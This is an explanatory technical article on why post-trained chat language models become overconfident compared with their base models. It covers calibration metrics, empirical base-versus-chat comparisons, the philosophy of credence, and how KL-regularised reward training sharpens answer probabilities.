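# Why chat-tuned language models lose the calibration of their base models, and what this says about where a model's credence lies

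## Calibration, credence and the two kinds of model compared

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and gives a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. On a multiple-choice question, some of those probabilities look like confidence. After the question, the options and the word "Answer:", a model might put 0.7 on the letter B and spread the rest over A, C and D. The model is well calibrated if the answers it gives with probability 0.7 are right about 70% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities.

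Models trained only to predict text are often close to calibrated, but the chat assistants built from them are usually overconfident. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, tested both versions of six open-weight models on MMLU, a benchmark of four-option exam questions from 57 disciplines. Chat training raised the accuracy of Qwen3 4B, one of the smaller models, from 68% to 73%, but it also widened the average gap between the probabilities the model gave its answers and how often those answers were right, from 0.04 to 0.24. The gap also grew in the other five models, though in some by much less, and OpenAI had reported the same pattern for GPT-4 in 2023.

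This is puzzling because chat training adjusts the weights of the finished text predictor. The same network therefore gives one probability for an answer before the adjustment and a different one afterwards, and it is unclear which of these, if either, is what the model believes.

### From a question to an answer distribution

A base model is a language model whose only training is next-token prediction. During training it sees a passage, produces its probabilities for the next token, and incurs a loss equal to the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually followed. Inside the network, each token in the vocabulary first receives a raw score, its logit. The softmax function then turns the logits z into probabilities that sum to 1:

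p(k) = exp(z(k)) / Σ exp(z(j))

This setup doesn't include questions or answers, so researchers have to write a question as text for the model to continue. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) used a format that has since become common. The prompt gives a question (who was the first president of the United States?), lists the options with labels ((A) Barack Obama, (B) George Washington, (C) Michael Jackson) and stops after "Answer:". The probabilities the model then assigns to the labels are its answer distribution. The labels give each answer a single probability. If the model had to write out its answer, the probability of the correct one would be split among "Washington", "George Washington, the first US president" and every other wording.

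There is a catch, which is that a base model may not continue with a letter at all. He, Cui and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Uncertainty Calibration of Aligned Language Models under the Multiple-Choice Setting*, found that base models from the Llama family, when shown an MMLU question with no solved examples before it, put little probability on all the letters together. He and colleagues split the probability of a letter into two factors:

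p(letter | question) = p(letter | question, format) × p(format | question)

Here "format" means that the reply opens with a choice of letter. Suppose a model puts probability 0.14 on B and 0.20 on the four letters combined. Its probability of B, given that it answers with a letter, is 0.14 / 0.20 = 70%, and this conditional probability is the one that matters for calibration. Treating the raw 14% as the model's confidence can make a base model look badly underconfident for reasons unrelated to the question. A few solved examples in the prompt bring the probability of a letter answer close to 1, and an opening parenthesis after "Answer:" also raises it substantially.

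### What chat training changes

A chat model is a base model trained further to answer users as an assistant. Post-training is all the training that follows text prediction. The standard recipe dates back to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which describes how OpenAI's GPT-3 was turned into InstructGPT without changing the architecture. Current pipelines keep the order of its stages and add more. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an open model family, describes base training followed by supervised fine-tuning, preference tuning and a further round of reinforcement learning. In such a round, the reward can come from a fixed rule, such as one that checks the answer to a maths problem.

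Supervised fine-tuning comes first, and it changes the training text but not the form of the loss. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors to write demonstrations of good answers, and trained GPT-3 on a set of roughly 13,000 prompts. *OLMo-Detect* (2026), which documents a recent pipeline of this type, describes the stage as next-token prediction on pairs of prompts and responses. The base model learned to predict whatever people had written, on any subject and with any degree of competence. Fine-tuning trains it to predict the answers of a small group of people who were following instructions about how an assistant should reply.

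Preference fine-tuning trains the model on people's preferences between answers instead of on a reference text. In Ouyang and colleagues' version, the model produces several answers to a prompt, people rank them, and a second network (the reward model) learns to predict the rankings. Reinforcement learning then shifts the chat model's probabilities towards answers that score well, normally with a penalty for moving too far from the supervised model. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced a simpler method, DPO, which needs no separate reward model. It takes pairs of answers and directly raises the probability of the preferred one and lowers that of the rejected one. Under both methods, an answer gains probability because people prefer it to the alternatives, and the training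 target no longer depends on how often the answer occurs in text. Rafailov and colleagues illustrate why this is desirable with a misconception that half of all people believe. A model should know about the misconception, but nobody wants it to assert the misconception in half of its replies.

### Calibration and how to measure it

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the standard definition. Take the model's top answer to each question, and call the probability on it the model's confidence. Calibration is perfect if, for every value p between 0 and 1,

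P(answer is correct | confidence = p) = p

*The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of calibration in language models. If a model has next-token calibration, 70% of the tokens it gives probability 0.7 do come next. Semantic calibration applies to answers to questions, and requires the model's probabilities to match how often the answers are correct. The two are very close when a question has lettered options, because the letter is both the next token and the answer. But a model could in principle have next-token calibration without semantic calibration. If it learned from text full of wrong answer keys, it would have to give wrong answers to predict that text well.

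No finite test can check the definition at every value of p, so researchers sort answers into bins of similar confidence and compute the expected calibration error (ECE):

ECE = Σ (share of answers in the bin) × |accuracy in the bin − average confidence in the bin|

Suppose a model answers 200 questions. It gives 100 answers with confidence 0.9, of which 70 are right, and 100 with confidence 0.6, of which 60 are right. The gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.2 in the first bin and 0 in the second. Each bin holds half of the answers, so the ECE is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.10. The ECE uses the absolute value of each gap, so it would also be 0.10 if the model had given the first 100 answers a confidence of 0.5. One therefore has to look at the bins to tell whether a model is overconfident or underconfident.

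A model can also have a low ECE even if its confidence is no help in deciding which answers to trust. The model in the example is right on 130 of 200 questions, or 65%. If it gave every answer a confidence of 0.65, its ECE would be zero, but it would have no discrimination, the ability of confidence to separate right answers from wrong ones. The usual measure of discrimination is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly picked right answer has higher confidence than a randomly picked wrong one, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 means no discrimination and 1 means perfect separation. The Brier score reflects both calibration and discrimination. It is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, and lower is better.

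| Confidence on the first 100 answers (70 right) | Confidence on the second 100 (60 right) | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.10 | 0.245 | 0.55 |
| 0.7 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.225 | 0.55 |
| 0.65 | 0.65 | 0 | 0.228 | 0.50 |

The second row is well calibrated, unlike the first, but has the same discrimination. The third row is as well calibrated as the second but has lost the little discrimination the other two have. That loss worsens the Brier score but doesn't change ECE.

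ECE figures from different papers don't always measure the same quantity. Kadavath and colleagues use ten bins with equal numbers of answers and count only the model's top option. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues use ten bins of equal width and count the probabilities of all four options. Comparing a base model with a chat model is therefore fairly safe within one paper but not across papers.

### Temperature scaling

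Temperature scaling is a very simple operation that can make a badly calibrated model well calibrated. It divides all the logits by a single positive number T before the softmax. Mattei and Loureiro show that this is the same as raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling so that they sum to 1. A T above 1 spreads the probabilities out, and a T below 1 sharpens them.

Take a chat model that gives A, B, C and D the probabilities 0.90, 0.06, 0.03 and 0.01. At T = 2.5 they become 0.57, 0.19, 0.15 and 0.09. Confidence in A has dropped by a third, but A is still first, B second, C third and D last. That holds for any T, because dividing by a positive number can't reorder the logits. So temperature scaling never changes which option the model picks, and its accuracy stays the same. (Between questions the order can shift a little. With more than two options, the new confidence depends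 on how the remaining probability was spread, so two questions can swap places and the AUROC can move slightly.)

Guo and colleagues choose T by minimising the log loss on held-out labelled examples. They were working with image and document classifiers, well before chat models, and adjusting T alone cut the ECE of one image classifier from 16.5% to 1.3%. Kadavath and colleagues tried the same thing on a model trained with RLHF, and T = 2.5 largely repaired its calibration on three evaluations. A high ECE alone is therefore weak evidence about what a model has lost, because it could reflect either real damage to the model's ability to tell good answers from bad ones or probabilities that are merely too sharp.

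### What a credence is

In philosophy, a credence is a degree of belief in a proposition, on a scale from 0 to 1. Someone who is 80% confident that it will rain tomorrow has a credence of 0.8 in that proposition. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology*, most Bayesian philosophers accept probabilism, a norm that requires credences to obey the rules of probability. No credence may be negative, the credences in a full set of mutually exclusive possibilities must sum to 1, and the credence in a proposition must equal the sum of the credences in the possibilities that make it true.

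These rules don't define credence. One traditional account ties credences to action, so that a credence of 0.8 in rain makes it acceptable to pay up to $80 for a ticket worth $100 if it rains. Another treats a credence as an estimate of a truth value, with 1 for true and 0 for false. Philosophers also disagree about whether credences are real mental states that help cause behaviour or only a compact description of a consistent pattern of choices. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, argue that researchers who speak of a language model's confidence generally mean a real internal state, and that the evidence for such states in language models is inconclusive.

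An answer distribution obeys the rules of probability because the softmax makes it sum to 1. That doesn't make it a set of credences, because it assigns probabilities to tokens rather than propositions. The claim that George Washington was the first president is the same proposition whether the prompt labels it (A) or (B), and a model can affirm it with "Yes", "sure" or "absolutely", each of which has its own probability. Keeling and Street point out that rewording the question can also change the probabilities without changing the proposition.

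Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) note in *Are Language Models Rational?* that a next-token probability measures how likely a token is to appear in a text, which is not the same as how strongly anyone believes what the text says. Deriving credences from these probabilities requires a principle for deciding which token probabilities count as a credence in which proposition. Hofweber and colleagues propose one, but Keeling and Street doubt that any simple principle works.

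### Three readings

There are three main ways to read the loss of calibration, and more than one of them could be partly true.

- On the objective reading, training for reward makes a token probability measure a choice where it used to measure an estimate, so there is no longer any reason for it to match accuracy.
- On the mixture reading, the base model's probabilities are a weighted blend over the many authors who might have written the text, and chat training narrows the blend.
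- On the hidden-credence reading, the chat model still has a calibrated degree of belief, which its assistant persona (the character in whose voice it writes) overstates.

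## What measurements of base and chat models show

### The first measurements

Much of the early evidence that base models are well calibrated comes from a 2022 study by Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic. They tested four base models, with between 800 million and 52 billion parameters, on every multiple-choice task in a large test collection called BIG-Bench, as well as on MMLU and a few other sets. Calibration improved with model size in almost every case, and also when the prompt contained five solved examples. The largest model was close to calibrated even on LogiQA, a set of logic questions that are hard for language models. Across the BIG-Bench tasks, accuracy and calibration had no noticeable correlation, so good calibration wasn't just a by-product of knowing the answers.

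But the format mattered a great deal. When Kadavath and colleagues replaced the last option with "none of the above", accuracy on MMLU dropped sharply and the probabilities for that option became badly calibrated. Even the largest model chose it too rarely, and twenty solved examples didn't help. This may be because a model only has to compare concrete options with each other, while "none of the above" requires it to judge whether each one is right. Yet on another test of that ability, in which it had to label a single proposed answer true or false, the largest model was well calibrated except at the extremes, where it was overconfident. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, also found good calibration in base models on open questions, which have no listed options, even in models with a billion parameters or fewer.

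OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compares the calibration of GPT-4's base and chat versions on the same subset of MMLU, using the probabilities of all four answer letters, not only that of the top answer. The base model was almost perfectly calibrated, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.007. After post-training, the ECE was 0.074. The two versions did equally well on average on the multiple-choice parts of the exams OpenAI tested, so GPT-4 doesn't seem to have lost much knowledge in post-training.

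GPT-4's ECE of 0.074 is low partly because it counts all four answer letters. Suppose a model is certain of every answer and wrong on 15% of questions. A quarter of the letters get probability 1, and 85% of those are right, a gap of 0.15. The other three quarters get probability 0, and 5% of those are right, a gap of 0.05. The ECE is then 0.25 × 0.15 + 0.75 × 0.05 = 0.075, about the same as GPT-4's. The base version of GPT-4 got about 14% of MMLU questions wrong, so if the subset was roughly as hard as the whole benchmark, the loss of calibration could have been severe.

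It's difficult to say more because OpenAI left out most of the set-up. OpenAI doesn't say which questions were in the subset, how the prompts were worded, whether they contained solved examples, or whether the chat version was given the questions in its usual conversation format. It also gives no details of the training method beyond the use of RLHF.

### Llama and its chat versions

He and colleagues made a similar comparison with open models. The base models were Llama and Llama 2, with between 7 and 70 billion parameters, and the chat models built on them were Vicuna and Llama-2-Chat, respectively. The seven tasks included answering exam questions, solving logic problems, detecting toxic comments and classifying film reviews. Each model answered with no solved examples in the prompt and then with five.

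Every chat model had a higher average ECE across the tasks than its base model. The accuracy gap between chat and base models shrank or reversed as the models got larger, but the calibration gap remained.

With bare letters as labels, the base models looked underconfident until they were given five solved examples, after which they were well calibrated. The chat models were overconfident with or without examples. The examples changed how likely they were to open with a letter, but barely changed their calibration. If chat models were miscalibrated only because they formatted answers differently, we would expect the examples to help them too.

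He and colleagues then tested more directly whether training on format or training on answers does the harm. They fine-tuned a 13-billion-parameter Llama base model on pairs of questions from the website Quora, where the task is to say whether the two questions are duplicates. The answers had the form "(A)" or "(B)", and the training came in three versions:

- In the first, only the opening parenthesis counted towards the loss, so the model learned to reply in the right format but got no training on which answer was correct.
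- In the second, only the letter counted.
- In the third, both counted.

He and colleagues tested all three models on MMLU without solved examples. The model trained only on the parenthesis had about the same accuracy, confidence and ECE as the base model had with five examples. The other two were overconfident. So a model can learn a new answer format and stay calibrated, while training on the answers to one narrow task can make it overconfident on different questions. This is good evidence about cause because the three runs differed only in which tokens the model was trained on. But the experiment used one base model and a very artificial kind of fine-tuning, and the researchers present it as a proof of concept. They don't know how to separate format from answer in open-ended replies, which make up most of what a chat model learns to write.

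The choice of training data also affects calibration. In *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Llama on each of two instruction datasets, cut to the same size: Alpaca, generated by an OpenAI model, and OpenAssistant, written by volunteers. Fine-tuning generally worsened calibration, both on MMLU and in predicting ordinary and factual text. Alpaca worsened it more than OpenAssistant did, and the harm grew with repeated passes over the data. Zhu and colleagues suspect that Alpaca's answers are too similar to each other, since the model expanded them from only 175 seed tasks. A further round of RLHF made little difference in their experiment, which is surprising because people often blame RLHF for the overconfidence.

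### Six current pairs

A chat model normally receives a question inside a chat template, which marks the user's turns and the assistant's, while a base model receives plain text. Comparing the two can therefore confuse the effect of the training with the effect of the template. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues separated these effects by testing each of their six pairs of models in three conditions: the base model with plain text, the chat model with the same plain text, and the chat model with its template. The prompts had no solved examples, and all of them ended with "Answer:".

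| Model | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, chat with template | ECE, base | ECE, chat without template | ECE, chat with template |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63% | 69% | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74% | 79% | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| Qwen3 4B | 68% | 73% | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81% | 83% | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49% | 58% | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.42 |
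| Gemma 3 27B | 73% | 74% | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| Average | 68% | 73% | 0.06 | 0.19 | 0.22 |

On average, post-training raised ECE by 0.13, and the template raised it by just under 0.03 more. Accuracy rose by almost 4 percentage points with post-training and by another point with the template. So most of the calibration loss comes from changes to the weights, and it appears even when the prompt looks nothing like a chat. This is consistent with He and colleagues' finding that, for the older Llama models, the template made little difference to ECE once the prompt contained five solved examples.

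The table also gives a rough idea of how confident these chat models are. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues describe their ECE as covering all four options, but some of the values are too high for that. By the same arithmetic as for GPT-4, a model that was certain of every answer and wrong on 42% of questions would have a four-option ECE of 0.21, but the figure for Gemma 3 4B is 0.42. The values fit much better as the ECE of the top answer alone. On that reading, the average confidence of a model that is overconfident throughout is its accuracy plus its ECE. This comes to about 0.90 for the chat version of Llama 3.1 70B, 0.97 for both Qwen3 models and almost exactly 1 for both Gemma models.

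Qwen3 30B is a more serious case than its ECE suggests. It gets only 17% of the questions wrong, so its ECE could hardly be much above 0.17 however confident it was. Only the two Llama models have confidence meaningfully below 100%.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues seem to have tested most of the models on only the 285 questions in MMLU's development set, since fifteen of the eighteen published accuracies are whole multiples of 1/285. A one-point change in accuracy would then amount to about three questions. With so few answers spread over ten bins, even a perfectly calibrated model would typically have an ECE of around 0.05 by chance, so most of these base models may be better calibrated than they look. In most of the pairs, the increase in ECE from post-training is far too large to be noise. The increase from the template is less certain, although it appears in all six pairs.

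Asking the models about their confidence doesn't remove the difference. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also presented each of the four options in turn, asked whether it was correct and took the probability of "true". The average ECE was 0.10 for the base models and 0.29 for the chat models with their template. When the models had to state a percentage instead, both kinds did much worse, at 0.39 and 0.61. (These figures really do cover all four options. They can be so high because the model judges each option separately, and nothing forces the four confidences to sum to 1.)

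### How the measurements can mislead

Small changes to a prompt can change how well calibrated a model appears. When He and colleagues used different solved examples, the ECE of some chat models changed a lot on some tasks, though the models stayed overconfident overall. Large base models were the most stable. The option labels had an even larger effect. In a chat template without examples, the chat models were underconfident when the labels were bare letters and overconfident when the labels had parentheses. Testing only bare letters could therefore have suggested that chat training makes models underconfident.

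This probably happens because chat models often begin with "Sure" or "Certainly" instead of the answer, which leaves less probability for the answer letters. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Wang and colleagues, which found that chat models' first-token probabilities don't match the answers they go on to write. Putting "Answer:" at the start of the assistant's turn makes a letter much more likely to come next, but it also puts the model in a situation that rarely comes up in normal use.

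Reasoning before answering makes the problem worse. By the time a model writes its answer letter, its reasoning has usually named the answer already, so the letter gets a probability close to 1 even if the reasoning was shaky. Nakkiran and colleagues predict that step-by-step reasoning can break calibration. In their theory, good calibration depends on whether a model can estimate the distribution of its answers before it starts to write, and it often can't when the problem has to be worked out. The probability of the final letter is therefore a poor guide to how confident a reasoning model was when it first read the question.

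The test questions may also have been in the models' training data. MMLU has been public for years, and OpenAI found that GPT-4's training data included a minority of its exam problems and, by accident, parts of BIG-Bench. A model that has memorised an answer will be both confident and right, so its calibration on those questions may be better than on new ones. This is a reason to distrust the very low ECEs of some base models. It matters less for the comparison with chat models, because both versions share the same pretraining. If the post-training data also contained test questions, the chat model would be more accurate and its measured overconfidence smaller, so contamination probably hides some of the gap, if it affects it at all.

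The most serious limitation of these comparisons is that they report calibration without discrimination. For example, Zhu and colleagues tested Pythia, a family of base models with between 70 million and 12 billion parameters, on MMLU. All scored only slightly better than random guessing, but ECE fell steadily with size because the larger models gave lower confidences. This could mean, as Zhu and colleagues suggest, that the larger models are more aware of what they can't do, but a model that put 25% on every option of every question would also have an excellent ECE at this level of accuracy.

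AUROC has the opposite limitation. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) points out that a model keeps the same AUROC if it inflates all of its confidences by the same amount. Determining what post-training has done therefore requires both AUROC and a measure of calibration, but neither the GPT-4 report nor the main comparisons by He and colleagues and by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues include AUROC.

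In the Brier scores that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues report, the average worsens from 0.15 for the base models to 0.23 for the chat models with their template. The chat version of Qwen3 4B, for example, is right on 73% of questions. If it gave every answer a confidence of 0.73, its Brier score would be 0.73 × 0.27 = 0.20. Its actual score is 0.25, so its probabilities do worse than a constant that carries no information about individual questions. Both Gemma chat models and, narrowly, the chat version of Qwen3 30B also score worse than a constant equal to their own accuracy. All six base models score better than theirs.

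Even this doesn't show that the chat models have lost discrimination, because probabilities that are merely too sharp can also make a Brier score very poor. Kadavath and colleagues largely corrected such probabilities with a single temperature adjustment.

### Exceptions and missing measurements

Loss of calibration is common but varies a lot. *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) compared many measures of uncertainty before and after instruction tuning and found that many deteriorated significantly. On one question set, though, the probabilities of the lettered options remained well calibrated for most models. The exceptions were the chat versions of Llama 2 and Mistral, whose probabilities were so far off that the paper calls them "anti-calibrated".

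The same chat model's calibration also varies by subject. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama-2-Chat, He and colleagues report a separate ECE for each MMLU subject, including 0.05 on high school government and politics, 0.31 on professional law and 0.37 on moral scenarios. Part of this spread is noise, because some subjects have few questions. But one would expect a large spread anyway if the model's confidence is always high. A model that is about 95% confident in everything will be nearly calibrated on subjects where it is right 95% of the time and badly overconfident on the hard ones.

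This may also explain the best-known example of a well-calibrated chat model. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) tested GPT-4 on questions from the US medical licensing exam. Among answers to which it gave an average probability of 0.96, 93% were right, compared with 55% for GPT-3.5 at similar confidence. The paper suggests that calibration may improve with scale, but the same result would appear if both models were nearly always confident and GPT-4 knew more medicine. Comparing GPT-4 with its base model on the same questions would help to decide between these explanations.

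In a few cases, fine-tuning improved calibration outright:

- Zhu and colleagues found that Llama was better calibrated on MMLU after one pass through the OpenAssistant data than before it, perhaps because it had become better at following instructions. The advantage disappeared with further passes.
- He and colleagues found some tasks on which a chat model had a lower ECE than a base model that was underconfident without solved examples. The chat model could lose this advantage once the prompt contained examples, as happened on HellaSwag, a test of commonsense reasoning.
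- *Unveiling Uncertainty* (2024) compared models that take images as well as text before and after fine-tuning, on questions about pictures. Calibration improved on more datasets than it worsened.

The first two results look like gains in following the format, which can outweigh the damage to calibration when the base model handles the format badly. The result for image models is harder to explain this way. These models may start out poorly calibrated on a kind of input they have only just learned to process, but the comparison doesn't test this.

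There is hardly any public evidence about the calibration of the strongest recent models. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the reports and model cards of nine model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. All nine give results on dozens of benchmarks but no calibration figure, although the researchers say they may have missed isolated cases elsewhere. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested GPT-5.2, but only compared its confidence in its own answers with its confidence in a user's. Without access to the base versions, outsiders can't repeat the before-and-after test. It's therefore unknown whether the newest models are as overconfident as the open-weight ones, or whether their developers have fixed the problem without saying so.

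### What needs explaining

Post-training usually raises the probability of a model's top answer by much more than it raises the chance that this answer is right, even when the base and chat models get the same questions, lettered options and plain-text prompt. In the six current pairs, this added between 0.02 and 0.32 to the ECE while accuracy went up. A good explanation should account for this, for why training a model only on the format of its answers left its calibration intact, and for why the effect is so much weaker in Llama 3.1 than in Gemma 3. It doesn't yet have to account for a loss of discrimination, because none of these comparisons has established one.

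## The first reading: the two kinds of training reward different answers

On the objective reading, chat models lose calibration because text prediction and preference fine-tuning score answers differently. A model trained to predict text gets the lowest loss by giving each answer a probability equal to how often it follows questions of that kind, while a model trained for reward scores best by putting nearly all the probability on its best guess. If this reading is right, a chat model's probability of 0.97 for answer B measures how likely the model is to choose B, and the model needn't be overestimating the chance that B is correct.

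### Why log loss favours calibrated probabilities

Suppose a model often meets questions with two possible answers, and its top answer is right 60% of the time. If it gives that answer probability q, its loss is −ln q when the answer is right and −ln(1 − q) when it is wrong. The average loss is

L(q) = −0.6 ln q − 0.4 ln(1 − q)

At q = 0.7 this comes to 0.696 nats (the unit of log loss with natural logarithms), and at q = 0.6 it is 0.673. The slope of the curve is −0.6/q + 0.4/(1 − q), which is zero only at q = 0.6, so no other value does as well. Whatever the accuracy, the expected loss is lowest when q equals it. Statisticians call a scoring rule proper when giving the true probability earns the best expected score.

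Log loss also penalizes overconfidence heavily. When the true probability is 0.6, a model that gives 0.7 does slightly worse than one that always gives 0.5, whose average loss is 0.693 nats. A model that gives 0.99 has an average loss of 1.85 nats.

But a proper loss doesn't guarantee a calibrated model. Guo and colleagues studied image classifiers that were badly overconfident even though they were trained with log loss. Nakkiran and colleagues attribute this to when training stops. People who train classifiers watch the error rate and often keep training after the loss on unseen examples has started to rise. Developers of language models watch that loss and stop before it rises.

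### Local loss optimality

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* explains calibration by assuming only that no simple adjustment to the finished model would lower its loss further. This is a much weaker assumption than that the model has reached the lowest possible loss, which no real model does. If a model is right only 60% of the time on questions where it is 70% confident, changing every such 70% to 60% would lower its loss, as calculated above. Training on log loss should already have found such an easy improvement.

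To make this precise for open questions, Nakkiran and colleagues group a model's possible outputs by meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" fall into one group. The model's confidence is the total probability of its most probable group. They consider every adjustment that multiplies the probability of each output in that group by a factor that depends only on the confidence, then rescales all the probabilities to sum to 1. A model is locally loss-optimal if no adjustment of this kind lowers its expected loss on the test questions. They prove that a model is perfectly calibrated on those questions if and only if it is locally loss-optimal.

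A short calculation shows why. Take the questions on which the model has confidence c and accuracy a, and multiply the probability of the top group by exp(t). The average loss changes by

ln(1 + c(exp(t) − 1)) − a·t

which for small t is about (c − a)·t. If the model is overconfident, c is greater than a and a slightly negative t lowers the loss. If it is underconfident, a slightly positive t does. Only when c equals a does neither help. Nakkiran and colleagues also prove an approximate version, in which a model is close to calibrated if and only if it is close to locally loss-optimal.

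The theorem holds for any model, however it was trained. Using it to predict how base models behave takes two more steps, neither of them fully proven. One is to assume that training on text prediction already captures any improvement that is easy to learn. Nakkiran and colleagues find this plausible and cite a related result by Błasiok and colleagues: if small networks can represent a set of adjustments, then none of those adjustments can improve a slightly larger network that has been trained to the lowest loss.

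The other step concerns which adjustments a model that writes one token at a time can easily learn. To make the answer Paris less likely in all its wordings, the model has to change its probabilities from the first token onwards, before it has settled on a wording. It therefore needs an estimate of how likely it is to end up saying Paris. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model with such an estimate at every point in its answer would need only a small extra circuit to make the adjustment, but they don't prove that training would find that circuit.

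They predict that a base model will be calibrated on questions like those in its training data if it can easily learn to predict the distribution of its own answers from the question alone. This condition doesn't depend on which answer is right, so researchers can check it without an answer key. It is trivially met on a question with lettered options, because the answer is the next token and the model outputs that token's distribution directly. This may be why base models are so well calibrated on tests like MMLU.

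### Open questions and step-by-step reasoning

Nakkiran and colleagues tested the prediction in more than 650 evaluations of base and chat models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. They used two sets of maths problems and two sets of factual questions, and included five solved examples in each prompt. They sampled 50 responses to each question, grouped them by meaning and took the largest group's share of the responses as the model's confidence.

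When base models had to answer in a short phrase or a single sentence, nearly all were well calibrated. This held even on SimpleQA, a set of factual questions selected because they were hard for OpenAI's models. More accurate base models were no better calibrated than less accurate ones, as the theory suggests, since its condition concerns a model's knowledge of its own answers.

As the theory predicts, the base models lost calibration when they reasoned step by step about the maths problems, but they became underconfident. On the easier maths set, the most common final answer was almost always right, but only a modest share of the samples agreed on it. For example, a model might reach the right answer in 28 of 50 attempts and give many different wrong answers in the rest. Its confidence would be 56%, even though its most common answer to questions of that type is nearly always correct. The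 same models were calibrated on the same problems when they had to answer immediately, so the subject matter wasn't the cause.

If a model can't predict its own answers, the theory gives no reason to expect calibration, but it doesn't predict overconfidence in particular. Chat models are usually overconfident, so the objective reading needs a further cause to explain the direction of the error.

Nakkiran and colleagues also tested their condition directly. They added a small set of trainable weights to base models from the Qwen2.5 family and trained these weights to predict the distribution of the model's final answers from the question alone. Models whose answer distributions could be predicted well this way were better calibrated. The evidence is a correlation across five model sizes and three response styles on one set of maths problems, and the difference between reasoning first and answering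 immediately could account for much of it.

The theory explicitly excludes questions unlike the training data. Nakkiran and colleagues wouldn't be surprised by poor calibration on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions that people often repeat in writing.

### The optimum under reward

The theorem connects calibration to proper losses, which preference fine-tuning doesn't use. Nakkiran and colleagues therefore see no reason to expect calibration after RLHF or DPO, though their theory doesn't rule it out. Predicting how this kind of training affects calibration requires working out which probabilities it favours.

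Write π₀(y) for the probability that the starting model gives to answer y, π(y) for the new probability, and R(y) for the reward. The standard objective is to maximise

Σ π(y) R(y) − β Σ π(y) ln(π(y) / π₀(y))

The first sum is the average reward. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the new probabilities have moved from the old ones, and β sets the price of moving. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives the derivation. One adds a multiplier λ to keep the probabilities summing to 1, then sets the derivative with respect to each π(y) to zero:

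R(y) − β (ln(π(y) / π₀(y)) + 1) + λ = 0

Since β and λ are the same for every answer, solving for π(y) gives

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) × exp(R(y) / β)

The new probability is proportional to the old one times a factor that grows exponentially with the reward. *EXACT* (2026) shows that this is the only maximum, because the objective is strictly concave. Rafailov and colleagues built DPO on the same formula, so the argument isn't limited to methods with a separate reward model. The formula is also older than language models. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces it through control theory in the 2000s and notes that physicists know it as the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution. (It can also be read as a Bayesian update, which matters for the mixture reading.)

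*Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) describes the two extremes of reward weight. If the reward has no weight, the starting model doesn't change. As the weight grows without limit, all the probability moves to the highest-reward answer among those with nonzero probability under the starting model. Chat training falls between these extremes.

### What happens to a 70% answer

Take a calibrated base model and a group of two-option questions that look alike to it. It gives A a probability of 0.7 on each, and A is right on 70% of them. Training then gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. On any single question, A earns either 1 or 0. But the model can't tell which questions are which, so its training effectively depends on the averages, 0.7 for A and 0.3 for B. The formula gives

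new odds of A = (0.7 / 0.3) × exp((0.7 − 0.3) / β)

With β = 0.2 the odds rise from 2.3 to about 17, a probability of 0.945. With β = 0.1 they rise to about 127, a probability of 0.992. A is still right 70% of the time, so a calibrated model has become badly overconfident without any change in what it can tell about the questions. Other starting points behave in the same way:

| Probability before training (equal to accuracy) | After training, β = 0.2 | After training, β = 0.1 |
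| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.55 | 0.668 | 0.769 |
| 0.60 | 0.803 | 0.917 |
| 0.70 | 0.945 | 0.992 |
| 0.80 | 0.988 | 0.999 |
| 0.90 | 0.998 | 1.000 |

The theorem about calibration uses the same operation, which multiplies the probability of the top answer by an exponential factor and then rescales. A model is calibrated when no such adjustment can lower its log loss. Here the size of the factor depends only on the model's confidence, so the reward pushes the model away from the calibration it had reached through text prediction.

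The change also looks a lot like a change of temperature. Let L be the log odds of an answer, ln(p / (1 − p)). The reward adds (2p − 1)/β to it. When p is close to one half, 2p − 1 is approximately L/2, so

new log odds ≈ L × (1 + 1/(2β))

Temperature scaling multiplies all log odds by a constant, which here is 3.5 for β = 0.2 and 6 for β = 0.1. The approximation is still good at 0.7, where multiplying the log odds by 3.5 gives 0.951 and the exact answer for β = 0.2 is 0.945. It overstates the effect for more confident answers. The match would be exact at every confidence level if the reward were the base model's log-probability for each answer, since *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* shows that adding such a term to the reward is equivalent to changing the base model's temperature.

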